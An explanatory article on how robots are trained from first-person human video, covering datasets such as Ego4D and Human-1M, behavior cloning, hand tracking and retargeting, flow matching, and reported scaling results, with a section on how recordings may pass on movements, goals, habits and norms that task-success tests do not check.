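# Learning robot behavior from first-person human video, and its alignment risks

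## First-person recordings and learning by imitation

Engineers increasingly train robots on video from cameras that people wear on the head or body while they work or do chores. This footage, called egocentric or first-person video, shows roughly what the wearer sees, including their hands, the things they handle, and whatever else is in front of them. Anyone else in the picture is called a bystander. The aim is to give robots manual skills that are hard to program and slow to teach on the robot itself. But the video records more than the skill, and it is not obvious which parts of it the robot learns.

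*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), published on the business site Huxiu, describes a typical case: a seamstress at a garment factory in China, given the pseudonym Zhang Li. Her factory handed out a headlamp-like device with a small camera at the front and offered workers 10 yuan an hour (well under two US dollars) on top of normal pay to wear it. Soon nearly every worker had one on. Zhang and her colleagues did the same work as before, spreading cloth flat, folding it over and sewing it, while the cameras recorded them. Once cleaned and labeled, such video is used to train robots.

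### Demonstrations, policies and two ways to learn

Suppose a company wants to use footage of this kind to make a robot fold shirts. A stretch of video showing one shirt going from crumpled to folded is a demonstration, a recording of a task that serves as an example to learn from. The company wants to end up with a policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next actions. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in Wang, Wu and colleagues' (2026) survey of the field, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, the policy is π(a | o, g), the probability of action a when the robot has observed o and has the task g, for instance the sentence "fold the shirt". For a robot with two arms, an action is a list of numbers that specify how far to shift and turn each wrist and how much to bend each finger.

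The most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations is behavior cloning, which means training it to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Cut the demonstrations into N moments. At moment i the person faced the situation oᵢ, with task gᵢ, and did aᵢ. Training then adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ, gᵢ)

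For each recorded moment, this formula takes the probability that the policy gave to what the person did next and adds a penalty that grows as that probability falls. If the policy gave the seamstress's next movement a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Many current systems use a related formula called flow matching, which *ACE-Ego-0* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents in full. The network receives a blend of random noise and the recorded motion and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the motion, so the target is still whatever the demonstrator did.

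The formula has no term for whether the shirt's fold is straight or whether a given movement helped. If the seamstress always smooths the cloth twice before folding it, the formula penalizes a policy for skipping the second smoothing, just as it would for skipping the fold.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward, a way of scoring outcomes under which the person's behavior would score well. The robot then looks for its own way to a high score. Zhang's footage might yield a reward for flat, square, stacked cloth, which a robot with two blunt grippers could pursue with movements very different from a seamstress's. In principle, this separates the purpose from the motion. But many different rewards fit the same behavior, so choosing one involves guesswork, and the large systems trained on first-person video mostly imitate instead.

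Many of those systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motion. It is built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text. In *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the vision-language model processes the camera image and the instruction, and a second network turns the result into a short sequence of upcoming wrist and finger movements. One test task comes close to the seamstress's trade. A two-handed robot alternately folds and rolls a T-shirt into a cylinder, then puts it in a basket. The model learned first from 20,854 hours of human video, then from a small set of recordings in which people and robots did similar tasks in similar scenes, and last from 20 demonstrations of shirt rolling on the robot itself.

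### Why developers want human video

Those last 20 demonstrations came from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and so produces examples in the robot's own actions. Teleoperation gives the cleanest data, but there is never enough of it. Wang and colleagues note that collecting it requires a physical robot, an operator, many repetitions of the task, and a scene to set up each time. The data is also specific to one robot. Robot datasets differ in their coordinate systems, in how the joints connect, and in how many commands per second the controller expects, as Li and colleagues point out, so a recording from one robot can't simply be used to train another.

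Recording a seamstress at work requires no robot, and she resets the scene herself when she reaches for the next piece of cloth. The chip company NVIDIA, which also develops the GR00T family of robot models, says it uses human video because a model can learn a broad range of manipulation skills before anyone has demonstrated each behavior on a physical robot, and because training can grow past the point where teleoperation stops scaling.

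易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that NVIDIA trained its latest model, GR00T 2, mostly on first-person human video. The training data included about 403,000 hours of this video, 10,000 hours of people working with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or about 17 hours of human video for every hour of teleoperation. GR00T 2, introduced on November 9, 2026, is a world action model, which predicts the coming camera images along with the robot's movements. In 易's example, a model pushing a part into a slot must predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Human video suits this design because footage of a person doing the same task shows what happens on contact, even when nobody has measured the hand's movements.

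Human video is usually called cheap, which describes the filming better than the finished data. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* reports that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. These figures are weak evidence, since they come from one anonymous expert's estimate, relayed from the publication ChinaTalk. Still, a high preparation cost is plausible because people or software must find the usable stretches, label them and work out where the hands were.

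### The collections

Computer-vision researchers made the first big collections of first-person video to test whether software could recognize, remember and anticipate what people do, not for use in robotics. EPIC-KITCHENS contains video of people cooking. Ego4D contains video from 931 people in nine countries. Ego-Exo4D, with 740 participants, adds footage from a second camera outside the wearer and ratings of each person's skill. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces one of the newest collections, lists the sizes of these and several later ones.

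| Collection | Hours | What comes with the video | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | about 100 | about 89,000 action segments with verb and noun labels | recognizing kitchen actions |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | tests of memory, forecasting and social interaction | understanding daily life on video |
| Ego-Exo4D | 1,286 | synchronized outside view; labels for steps and proficiency | studying skilled activity |
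| EgoDex | 829 | 3D hand tracking from a headset | learning manipulation |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | little beyond the video itself | covering real work at scale |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 10,000 open, 100,000 planned | 3D hand and body pose | learning manipulation |
| HumanCOIN | 12,500 | estimated gaze; muscle signals for 2,500 hours, brain signals for 500 of those | recording traces of intent |
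| Human-1M | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 open | head and hand tracking; language labels | training robot models |

EgoDex marks a shift towards recording people specifically for robot learning. Participants wore Apple Vision Pro headsets, which tracked their wrists and fingers as they did 194 tabletop tasks with everyday objects. Zheng and colleagues added these 829 hours to a far larger body of rougher video because the hand positions were more exact. EgoVerse tailored its data further to robots by collecting human demonstrations in which the task and surroundings resemble the robot's. Egocentric-10K instead collected a large amount of video of ordinary activity. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrange these kinds of data in a pyramid, with a large amount of plain video at the base, a smaller amount with reliable hand movements above it, and a little that closely matches the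 robot at the top.

The largest existing collection appears to be NVIDIA's Human-1M. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, a blog post relaying the company's announcement, gives its total as one million hours. The 100,000 open hours are better documented, since Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise* on NVIDIA's own site, lists 100,000 hours of open first-person data among the training material for GR00T 2. O’Shei says NVIDIA is keeping the other 900,000 hours to itself, but 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026) reports that partners in the Cosmos Coalition, an NVIDIA-led group, can use the full set. The same report mentions three synchronized camera views.

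Openly documented research is catching up with these quantities. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compares robot policies initially trained on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video. According to 易, the Chinese retailer JD.com announced in April 2026 that it planned to gather 10 million hours within two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. The American robot maker Figure has counted 37.5 million uploads to its recording app Index, but this gives little indication of how many hours of video it has collected.

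Recordings of the same length can also differ in what the wearers were doing. Zhang Li was making clothes, as she would have done without the camera. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in India, where factory workers were asked to wear GoPro cameras on the job. This activity is close to natural, though people may act more carefully when they know they are being filmed. Commissioned recordings are less natural. Figure pays members of the public to film themselves cooking and tidying. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers for first-person video and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories. Laboratories commission the most repetitive recordings. Zheng and colleagues had people perform 344 tabletop tasks about 30 times each,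 and Sun and colleagues collected 500 human demonstrations of a single task, folding a cloth.

Repetition helps with training because the task has a clear start and finish, the camera sits where the robot's camera will sit, and the researchers can vary one thing at a time. Sun and colleagues, for example, set aside 100 of their 500 demonstrations for unfamiliar objects and another 100 for unfamiliar scenes. But someone folding the same cloth for the thirtieth time wants to finish the session and satisfy the instructions, not to have a folded cloth. The recordings also leave out interruptions, such as a colleague who needs the table, and decisions that a cloth isn't worth folding. HumanCOIN contains both scripted and unscripted recordings. Its wearers moved freely in the 10,000 hours that have only video and estimated gaze, and worked from a task sheet in the 2,000 hours that add muscle sensors.

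### What the sensors add

A head camera by itself records the hands, the cloth and the order of the steps, but it mixes the motion of the hands with the motion of the head. When the seamstress turns her head, a hand lying still on the table slides across the picture. Wang and colleagues note that the two motions cannot be separated using hand positions measured relative to the camera. Motion sensors help because a headset can measure how the head moved, and wrist trackers can measure where the wrists are in the room. Without these sensors, software estimates the camera's path from the video, with more error.

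Gloves can track fingers even when the object they are holding hides them from the camera. Zheng and colleagues used gloves that log the position and orientation of 25 joints in each hand, and added wrist cameras to film the grip up close. An eye tracker shows what the wearer is attending to, often just before the hand moves. HumanCOIN, however, estimates most of its gaze data from headband video and tracks the eyes directly only in a controlled setting at a fixed desk.

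Touch is the rarest signal in first-person recordings. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a wearable system that records touch along with video, whole-body motion and finger movement. Its 100 hours of recordings mainly show professional work. An armband that reads the electrical activity of the forearm muscles can provide the same information indirectly, because the muscles tighten in proportion to the weight a person expects to lift, even before the object leaves the table.

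Datasets recorded with more instruments generally contain fewer hours. HumanCOIN drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000 and then to 500 as muscle and brain sensors are added, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rising cost of collection. Human-1M has ten thousand times as many hours as EgoExplorer. The datasets large enough to give a robot broad skill were therefore generally recorded with the fewest instruments.

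### What recordings leave out

The most obvious thing missing from first-person recordings is force. Two fingers pinching a shirt look much the same whether they press lightly or hard. The difference hardly matters for cloth, but it does for a ripe tomato or someone's wrist. Wang and colleagues state more generally that camera images cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot needs to carry out the task.

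Human video contains no robot commands because no robot was there. A teleoperated demonstration logs the motor commands along with the video. For a human demonstration, software has to reconstruct an equivalent from the visible motion of the hand. Li and colleagues warn against treating these reconstructions as equal in quality to logged commands, because they jitter and go wrong when something blocks the view. A robot's policy also normally takes the robot's current joint positions as input. Human video has no counterpart, so Zheng and colleagues use a learned placeholder.

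Failed attempts are easier to overlook. A policy trained only on successful folds has no example of what to do after dropping the shirt. Natural recordings contain slips, but these are usually unlabeled, and behavior cloning trains the policy to reproduce them like any other action. HoloAssist, a 166-hour collection of recordings in which one person guides another through a task, is unusual in labeling mistakes and the corrections that followed. Commissioned recordings probably contain fewer slips. The Chinese data company Mifeng pays wearers per hour of valid footage and discards the rest, 易 reports. This gives wearers a financial incentive to start again after a fumble.

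Then there are the person's reasons. Wu and colleagues put the problem in one line:

p(a | o) = ∫ p(a | o, z) p(z | o) dz

Here z is the wearer's state at that moment, called intent. Behavior cloning learns the left side, the probability of each action given what the camera saw. The right side breaks that probability down by state. People in the same visible situation may be in different states, which lead to different actions, and the policy learns the average over those states. Suppose the seamstress folds shirts tightly for shipping and loosely, collar up, for a shop display. If nothing in the picture distinguishes the two orders, the policy learns how often each fold occurs but not what it is for.

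HumanCOIN is meant to narrow this gap with gaze, muscle activity and brain signals. These are partial traces of z, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that they identify it. Their z is also narrower than intent in the everyday sense, which covers what someone was trying to bring about and why. For example, an armband may detect that the seamstress expected a heavy bundle, but not that the order was late.

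### Alignment, matching and four things a recording may pass on

In AI safety, alignment means how well a system's behavior fits what people want. For a robot, that includes the people it serves and others it affects, such as a visitor who never gave it an instruction. Robotics papers use the same word for similarity between human and robot recordings. Sun and colleagues use "human-robot alignment" to mean that the human recordings resemble the robot's own in viewpoint, speed of motion and style of behavior, and Zheng and colleagues call their paired human and robot recordings aligned in the same sense. "Matching" is a better name for this property, because a robot could copy a person's movements exactly and still fold a shirt that its owner had laid out to wear. "Better alignment" in a technical paper can sound like an improvement in safety when it means only that two cameras were mounted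 at the same height.

A robot may learn one thing from a recording of someone folding shirts and miss another. It may learn a movement, the path that the hands take through the air. It may learn a goal, such as a flat shirt that fits its box, which it could reach by quite different movements. It may learn a habit, a regular way of acting that the task does not require, such as smoothing the cloth a second time. It may also learn a norm, a shared expectation about how to act around other people. In a workshop, for example, people might be expected not to reach across a colleague or move her things.

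Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A policy can reproduce the movement but fail to reach the goal if the shirt starts out inside-out. It can also reach the goal while copying an unwanted habit or ignoring social norms. Each therefore needs its own test, but robotics researchers usually test task performance. Zheng and colleagues scored shirt rolling by whether the robot succeeded and how much of the task it completed. A robot that rolled the shirt and put it in the basket would score just as high if it knocked someone's coffee off the table along the way.

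## How video of a person becomes training data for a robot

A ten-second clip of the seamstress spreading a shirt flat and folding one sleeve across it contains 300 images at 30 images per second. Behavior cloning needs an action for each image, so software has to estimate the actions from the video and convert them into a form that fits a robot. The policy learns from these estimates, including their errors.

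### Choosing the clips

Much of the raw video never becomes training data. Li and colleagues converted six video collections for their model ACE-Ego-0, keeping only clips of 4 to 30 seconds whose captions named both a manipulation, such as "fold", and an object, such as "shirt". They dropped clips in which a detector found a face with confidence above 0.5, because a clear face usually means the video shows someone other than the camera wearer at work. Later filters removed clips where neither hand moved much or where a hand's position jumped implausibly.

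These filters work well for teaching arm movements, but they probably also remove evidence about how people behave around each other. For example, they could drop a clip of a colleague leaning in to ask a seamstress a question, because his face is in the picture and her hands are still while she waits for him to finish. They also remove more from some datasets than others. Ego4D's 3,670 hours of daily life yielded 217 hours of labeled clips, while EgoDex's 829 hours of tabletop tasks yielded 777. Part of that difference is harmless, since video of a walk to the shops doesn't need hand labels, but the converted data looks much more like a series of set tasks than the original video did.

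### Locating the camera and the hands

The software first separates the movement of the seamstress's hands from the movement of her head. It picks out fixed points in the room, such as the corners of the table, and uses their shifting positions in the video to work out how the camera moved. This method, called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), produces a map of the room and, for every image, the camera's position and direction in that map. Zheng and colleagues ran SLAM on the video for EgoScale.

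With a single camera, the scale of the map is uncertain, because a small table nearby looks the same as a large one farther away. *EgoForesight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving hands and objects can also disturb the estimate of the camera's path, and any error there carries over into the path of the hands.

Another program finds the hands in each image and fits a 3D model to them. Zheng and colleagues keep 21 points per hand, one at the wrist and the rest along the fingers. The model always has five complete fingers, so when the shirt covers three of them, the program estimates their positions from the visible part of the hand and from the hand shapes in its training data. Wang and colleagues describe a method, HaWoR, that also estimates the motion of hands that have left the picture.

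Fitting each image separately makes the estimated hand position jitter. Li and colleagues therefore fit the whole path at once, keeping it close to the hand in every image while avoiding sudden changes of speed or direction. This removes the jitter but can also smooth out movements that really were abrupt.

### Measuring the wrist from where it started

The software now has two poses for each image, where a pose is a position together with an orientation. T(t) is the pose of the camera in the map at time t, and H(t) is the pose of the wrist relative to the camera. Combining them gives the pose of the wrist in the map, W(t) = T(t)H(t). Zheng and colleagues then compute the wrist's relative motion:

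ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹W(t)

Time 0 is the start of an action chunk, the short sequence of upcoming movements that the policy predicts at once. A single clip contains many chunks. The inverse W(0)⁻¹ expresses the later pose relative to the wrist's pose at time 0, so ΔW(t) gives how far the wrist has moved and turned since then, measured along the hand's initial axes.

Suppose the seamstress moves her hand 20 cm to the right. Seen from above, a position is a pair of numbers, centimeters to the right and centimeters forward. The camera starts at (0, 0) in the map, and her wrist starts at (10, 40) relative to it. During the movement, her head and the camera drift 5 cm to the right, so the wrist ends at (25, 40) relative to the camera. In the picture alone, the wrist appears to move 15 cm. Adding the camera's new position, (5, 0), puts the wrist at (30, 40) in the map, 20 cm from where it started.

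The map depends on the camera too, since software commonly lays it out from the camera's first position and direction. If the seamstress happened to be looking to her right when the recording began, "forward" in the map means her right. The same movement then has quite different coordinates:

| | She first faced the table | She first faced right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist at the start | (10, 40), fingers pointing forward | (−40, 10), fingers pointing left |
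| Wrist at the end | (30, 40), fingers pointing forward | (−40, 30), fingers pointing left |
| Change in map coordinates | 20 cm to the right | 20 cm forward |
| ΔW | 20 cm to the hand's right | 20 cm to the hand's right |

Subtracting the positions gives a different answer for each map, but ΔW comes out the same because it measures the movement against the hand. This holds for any change of map. A new map replaces every W(t) with GW(t), where G is one fixed shift and rotation, and G cancels:

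(GW(0))⁻¹GW(t) = W(0)⁻¹G⁻¹GW(t) = W(0)⁻¹W(t)

Only errors that stay fixed throughout the chunk cancel this way. If the tracker drifts by 3 cm during the movement, the label is 3 cm off. If it overestimates the scale of the room by 10 percent, the label is 22 cm instead of 20.

Zheng and colleagues control their robot's arms with the same kind of relative motion, so "20 cm to the hand's right" can describe a movement of the seamstress's wrist or the robot's. Li and colleagues instead describe human and robot movements from the viewpoint of the head camera, so that the actions and the image share one set of directions. To run the policy, they convert its output using the known position of the robot's camera.

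### Fitting human fingers to a robot hand

Wrist motion transfers easily because a robot arm can usually put its wrist where a person would. Finger motion is harder to transfer because the robot hands in EgoScale, which have 22 joints each, are proportioned differently from human hands. Converting recorded human motion into motion a given robot can perform is called retargeting. For these hands, it means searching for the 22 joint angles that best reproduce the 21 points on the human hand without bending any joint past its limit.

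Zhang and colleagues describe the full procedure for the same robot hand. The program first lengthens each segment of the human fingers by roughly 10 to 30 percent to match the robot's. It then looks for joint angles that bring the robot's fingers close to the lengthened human ones. While the thumb and a fingertip are more than 4 cm apart, the program matches the shape of the whole finger. As they get closer, it puts more weight on the fingertip, equal to (4 − d)/2, where d is the gap in centimeters, and capped at 0.7. At 3 cm, the weight is 0.5. An extra term pulls the robot's thumb and fingertip together, because a pinch that stops slightly short would drop the cloth.

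The last steps clean up the recorded motion, but they can also add movements the person never made. A smoothing filter moves each joint only a fifth of the way towards its new angle per image. After a sudden movement, the robot's fingers need five images, or a sixth of a second, to cover two-thirds of the distance. When tracking fails, the program repeats the last valid pose. It flags these moments, but flagging alone does not exclude them from training, so a hand that disappeared under a shirt can become an example of a hand holding still.

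The program keeps the robot's joints within their limits, but it has no representation of the shirt and no rule about touching it, so the fingertips may close just above the cloth or inside it. Even a path that looks right can fail on the robot. Wang and colleagues note that the robot may lose contact or let the object slip because the video showed neither force nor friction. Some methods, such as SPIDER, use a physics simulation to adjust the movement until it is physically possible. This supplies plausible forces, but they depend on the weight and friction assumed in the simulation, since nobody measured the forces the seamstress's fingers applied.

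Many robots have a gripper with two jaws instead of a hand. For these, Li and colleagues reduce the human hand to one number, the distance from the thumb to the palm. They treat 4 cm as closed and 10 cm as open, so 7 cm is half open. If the distance varies by less than 1.5 cm over most of a clip, they assign a constant neutral value. If the seamstress held her scissors throughout a clip, the labels would therefore not show that she was gripping anything.

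The finished robot's performance depends a good deal on the choice of finger label. Zheng and colleagues trained otherwise similar policies, each on one of three kinds of label. With wrist motion alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors in them produced implausible joint angles and unstable grips. The 22 joint angles gave the most consistent results. All the policies later received some training on robot demonstrations, but it did not make up for poor finger labels.

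### Training the policy with flow matching

The clip is now a series of images with wrist movements and finger settings attached. Li and colleagues cut the movements into two-second chunks. They measure the chunks in seconds rather than in steps because recordings run at different rates. Two seconds is 20 steps on a robot that accepts 10 commands per second, but 60 steps in a video with 30 images per second. For each chunk, the policy receives the instruction and the image from the start of the chunk, and has to produce the movements that followed.

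Flow matching trains the policy to turn random numbers into such movements. Consider just one number, the 20 cm that the wrist moved to the right. Training draws a random value, say 4, and blends it with the recorded one:

x = s × 20 + (1 − s) × 4

At s = 0.25, the blend x is 8. The network receives x, s, the image and the instruction. Its target output is 20 − 4 = 16, the full step from the random value to the recorded movement. Training repeats this for many clips, random values and blends, each time adjusting the network to bring its output closer to the target.

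When the policy runs on a robot, there is no recorded movement to blend in, so the computer starts with only a random value. It feeds that value to the network, then moves the value part of the way in the direction the network outputs. ACE-Ego-0 does this four times. If the outputs were perfect, a value starting at 4 would move to 8, 12, 16 and then 20.

This indirect method helps when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose half the workers in the factory fold the right sleeve first and half fold the left. A network trained only to minimize its average error would predict a movement toward a point between the sleeves. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the right sleeve and others to the left, about as often as the workers chose each.

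Human video alone doesn't complete the training. In the second stage of EgoScale's training, Zheng and colleagues matched 50 hours of human recordings with 4 hours of robot recordings. The people wore cameras placed like the robot's, and the researchers tracked their hands with the same equipment that operators use to control the robot. This stage connects human movements to the robot's sensors and commands. The last stage used demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 per task.

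### Giving unreliable labels less weight

If training treated the seamstress's estimated movements as if they were as accurate as a robot's own logs, the policy would learn the tracking errors as though they were part of the skill.

Li and colleagues reduce the influence of human labels by multiplying the entire human part of the training penalty by 0.1. Within that part, an error in the wrist's position has a weight of 1, but an error in its rotation or in the gripper setting has a weight of only 0.001, because the rotation and gripper estimates are much less stable. ACE-Ego-0 therefore learns where to move the wrist from human video, but has to learn how to turn it and when to close the gripper mostly from robot data.

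They also adjust the weight from moment to moment. For each collection, they find the speed and abruptness that 95 percent of movements stay below. A movement within those limits keeps its full weight. One at q times a limit gets a weight of e^(−1.5(q − 1)), with a minimum of 0.2, so a movement at twice the limit keeps about 22 percent of its weight.

This works well when a hand seems to jump across the table, but smoothness is an imperfect sign of accuracy. A smooth path keeps its full weight even if it is in the wrong place. Real movements that are quick may lose most of their weight, including some that people make to avoid harm, such as snatching a hand away from a hot iron.

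The weighting still seems useful. On 24 simulated household tasks, removing it lowered ACE-Ego-0's success rate from 72.8 to 69.2 percent. A version trained with no human video reached 68.3 percent, so most of the benefit of the human video depended on giving its labels less weight. Each figure comes from 1,200 trials, so chance could explain part of a gap this small.

Zhang and colleagues use one reliability value per source, 1 for robot data and 0.2 for human video. They multiply the penalty for action errors by this value and also use it to set how much random noise goes into the flow-matching blend. On average, the blend keeps 40 percent of a robot action but only 22 percent of a human one. Under heavier noise, small finger movements disappear and the network mainly learns the broad shape of the motion. Fine human finger movements often don't suit a robot hand anyway.

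Setting the value to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 gave nearly the same success rate in simulation, and each did better than trusting human labels fully. The choice of 0.2 therefore reflects a general distrust of the source, and we can infer little from it about how many labels are wrong. The same value also applies to clear and blurred clips alike, unlike Li and colleagues' weights, which vary from moment to moment.

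Besides the labels, EgoForesight uses what happened next in the video. If the sleeve soon lies across the shirt, the seamstress's hand must have carried it there, even if the tracker put the hand somewhere else. During training, a copy of the network, called the teacher, receives a summary of the actual later image. The network that will control the robot receives a noisy version of that summary and learns to match the teacher's internal signals. On the robot, no later image exists yet, so the network has to predict the outcome from the current image.

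The teacher is not a fully independent check, because it also receives the noisy action label. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by initializing it from a model trained on robot demonstrations and better-screened human video. In a test with a tenth of the training data, the teacher's information about outcomes helped at least as much as discounting noisy labels. The reliability value alone raised success in simulation from 52.0 to 54.3 percent, the teacher alone raised it to 56.3, and both together raised it to 58.6.

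### Painting a robot over the person

The approach described so far takes movements from the video but leaves the images unchanged, so the training images show a human arm while the robot's camera will show a metal one. Wang and colleagues, whose survey divides the field into four routes, describe methods that convert both the images and the movements into robot form.

Phantom, a simple example, estimates the pose of the hand, erases the human arm, fills in the background, and draws a computer-generated robot in the same place. It then pairs each edited image with a robot action derived from the hand pose. In the tests that Wang and colleagues report, a policy trained on these pairs ran on a robot without any robot demonstrations. Masquerade applies the same idea to everyday first-person video and draws a two-armed robot that follows both hands, but it still needs robot demonstrations. The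 part of the network that processes images first trains on the edited video by predicting where points on the robot will be. The demonstrations are then used to train the policy.

WARPED reconstructs the scene in 3D and redraws it from the viewpoint of the robot's wrist camera. It needs no robot demonstrations, but it does require a separate scan of the workspace.

The edited video shows a robot successfully folding a shirt, although no robot has attempted that fold. The software has to fill in whatever the human arm was covering, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can alter the handled object or where the hand touches it. The drawn gripper holds the shirt where the human fingers held it, whether or not a real gripper could keep hold there. An error in the hand's estimated position shifts both the drawn robot and the action label, so the two may match and still be wrong.

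### Extracting contact points and object paths

A second route leaves the images unchanged and extracts only certain facts about the task. VRB, for instance, learns from human video where people touch an object and which way they then move it. For a drawer, this might be a point on the handle and a direction away from the cabinet. Wang and colleagues explain that such predictions can guide a robot's own exploration or support a policy trained on demonstrations. In either case, the detailed control has to be learned from experience on the robot. Wang and colleagues also include in this group methods that infer a reward from video, as well as ACE-Ego-0, because it learns from explicit hand movements.

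*Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (Yoshida, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) uses the path of the handled object in place of the hand's path, so a robot model can learn from ordinary video without hand tracking. For each clip, a language model that accepts images identifies the object and when the action starts and ends. Other software then follows points on the object in 3D and removes the camera's movement by aligning each view with the first. Comparing the object's shape from one image to the next shows how it turned. The resulting series of positions and rotations is used in training as if it recorded movements of the robot's hand.

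The method often goes wrong, so Yoshida and colleagues filter the results. They discard an example if the supposed object moves with the background, because the software has probably tracked something nobody touched. They also discard it if the object moves implausibly far, because the views probably failed to line up. These two checks left 45,157 of 124,559 examples, about 36 percent.

Even a correct path contains no signal for opening or closing the gripper, so the robot has to learn that from demonstrations. For their tests on a real robot, Yoshida and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks in which the robot put a carrot or an onion into a pot or a bowl. The method also suits vegetables better than clothes, because a single rotation can describe how a carrot turns but not how a shirt moves while one sleeve folds over the rest.

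Contact points are incomplete in a similar way. As Wang and colleagues note, the points where people touched an object are only some of the places a robot could touch it, and knowing the right place to touch doesn't determine how hard to press.

### Learning what to look at

Human video can also train only the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into useful features, without providing any actions. R3M trains an encoder this way on Ego4D. The encoder learns to produce similar features for frames close together in time and different features for frames far apart in time, and R3M also links the video to written descriptions. The encoder then stays fixed while robot demonstrations train a policy that uses its features. This method needs no hand tracking, so it avoids the errors that come with it, but all the movements have to come from robot data.

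The features can still miss information the robot needs. Wang and colleagues point out that time is a rough guide to progress. If the seamstress pauses for five seconds, the images before and after the pause may show the shirt in the same state. The moment her fingers first touch the cloth lasts a fraction of a second, and a method that smooths over time can blur it. The features are also coarse, so those that identify a cup may not distinguish picking it up from pushing it. A robot could therefore recognize the objects on the table but learn little from the video about what to do with them.

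### Latent actions and world models

The remaining route is to learn from the changes between images. LAPA, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' survey, uses two networks. One compares an earlier image with a later one and compresses the change into codes from a limited set. The other receives the earlier image and the codes and learns to predict the later image. Because the codes hold so little information, training leads them to capture the largest changes. Nobody specifies what each code means, but one might come to represent a hand moving left. These codes, called latent actions, stand in for the movement data that nobody recorded.

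A policy can then learn to predict the codes from an image and an instruction. To use the policy on a robot, developers replace the network's output part with one that produces robot actions, then train it on robot demonstrations. NVIDIA used the same idea for GR00T N1, an early model in its series, which learned from first-person human video with latent action labels alongside real and synthetic robot data.

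In first-person video, the largest change between frames often comes from the wearer turning her head. A code may then represent the camera's movement, which is useless for controlling a robot arm. Some methods reduce this problem by separating the hands from the background. MVP-LAM instead requires a code from one camera to predict what a second camera recorded at the same moment, which favors changes that both cameras captured. Neither approach recovers force, because a light press and a firm one that look alike get the same code. Fine movement can also be lost. Yoshida and colleagues describe LAPA's results as strong for pushing but mediocre for picking up and placing objects.

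A world model predicts what will happen after an action. DreamDojo learns first from first-person human video, with latent actions in place of real ones, and then from recordings from the target robot, so that it accepts that robot's commands. It can then simulate several possible movements before the robot makes any. A separate model scores the predicted results so that the robot can carry out the best movement.

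This could let a robot reject a harmful movement before making it, provided the predicted consequences are correct. Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic-looking prediction may still misrepresent a contact or show something the robot cannot do. They recommend changing the proposed action to check that the predicted outcome changes with it. For example, a model trained mostly on videos of people folding shirts successfully might predict a neatly folded shirt even for a grip that would let the cloth slip.

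## How much skill passes from people to robots

Researchers usually measure how much a robot learns from human video by training policies with and without the video and comparing them on physical tasks. Three recent studies report detailed numbers. One used 20,854 hours of video, another used a few hours per task, and the third used 30 minutes per task.

The studies report different kinds of scores. A success rate counts only attempts that finish the whole task, while a completion score gives partial credit. In EgoScale's shirt-rolling test, a first fold earns 0.3, a compact roll earns 0.8, and putting the roll in the basket earns the full 1.0. An average completion score of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that 71 percent of attempts succeeded.

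### Twenty thousand hours of video

Zheng and colleagues tested EgoScale on five tasks that need nimble fingers: rolling a shirt, separating one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid between tubes with a syringe. They trained each version of the model twice from different random starting points and gave each policy about 10 attempts per task. Before each attempt, the evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference image, so every policy faced nearly the same scene.

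To measure the effect of the amount of human video, they trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it. They then trained the models on robot demonstrations of each task, skipping the stage with matched human and robot recordings. Average task completion rose with each increase in video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000.

The general video overlapped somewhat with the tests. Its most common activities include folding clothes, ironing and assembling boxes, so the model had trained on a lot of footage of cloth before the T-shirt task.

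A larger sample also contains more places and objects, so these results do not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, separated the two for a humanoid robot that walks up to objects and handles them. They held the data at 100 robot and 300 human demonstrations and changed only the number of places where people had recorded. In a new place, a policy trained on robot data alone scored 57.5 percent. The score rose with each place added to the human data and reached 82.5 percent with three places. *HumanScale* (2026) found steady gains from 100 to 5,000 hours of human video and also attributes them to the variety of the recordings.

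### A formula for the gain

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted people's movements in 2,000 clips kept out of training. The error L is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded motion of the wrists and fingers. They fitted this formula to the five models:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours of human video, but the formula then gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared difference. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even the most favorable constants that round to 0.024 and 0.003 give an error slightly below zero. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, which is probably the intended unit.

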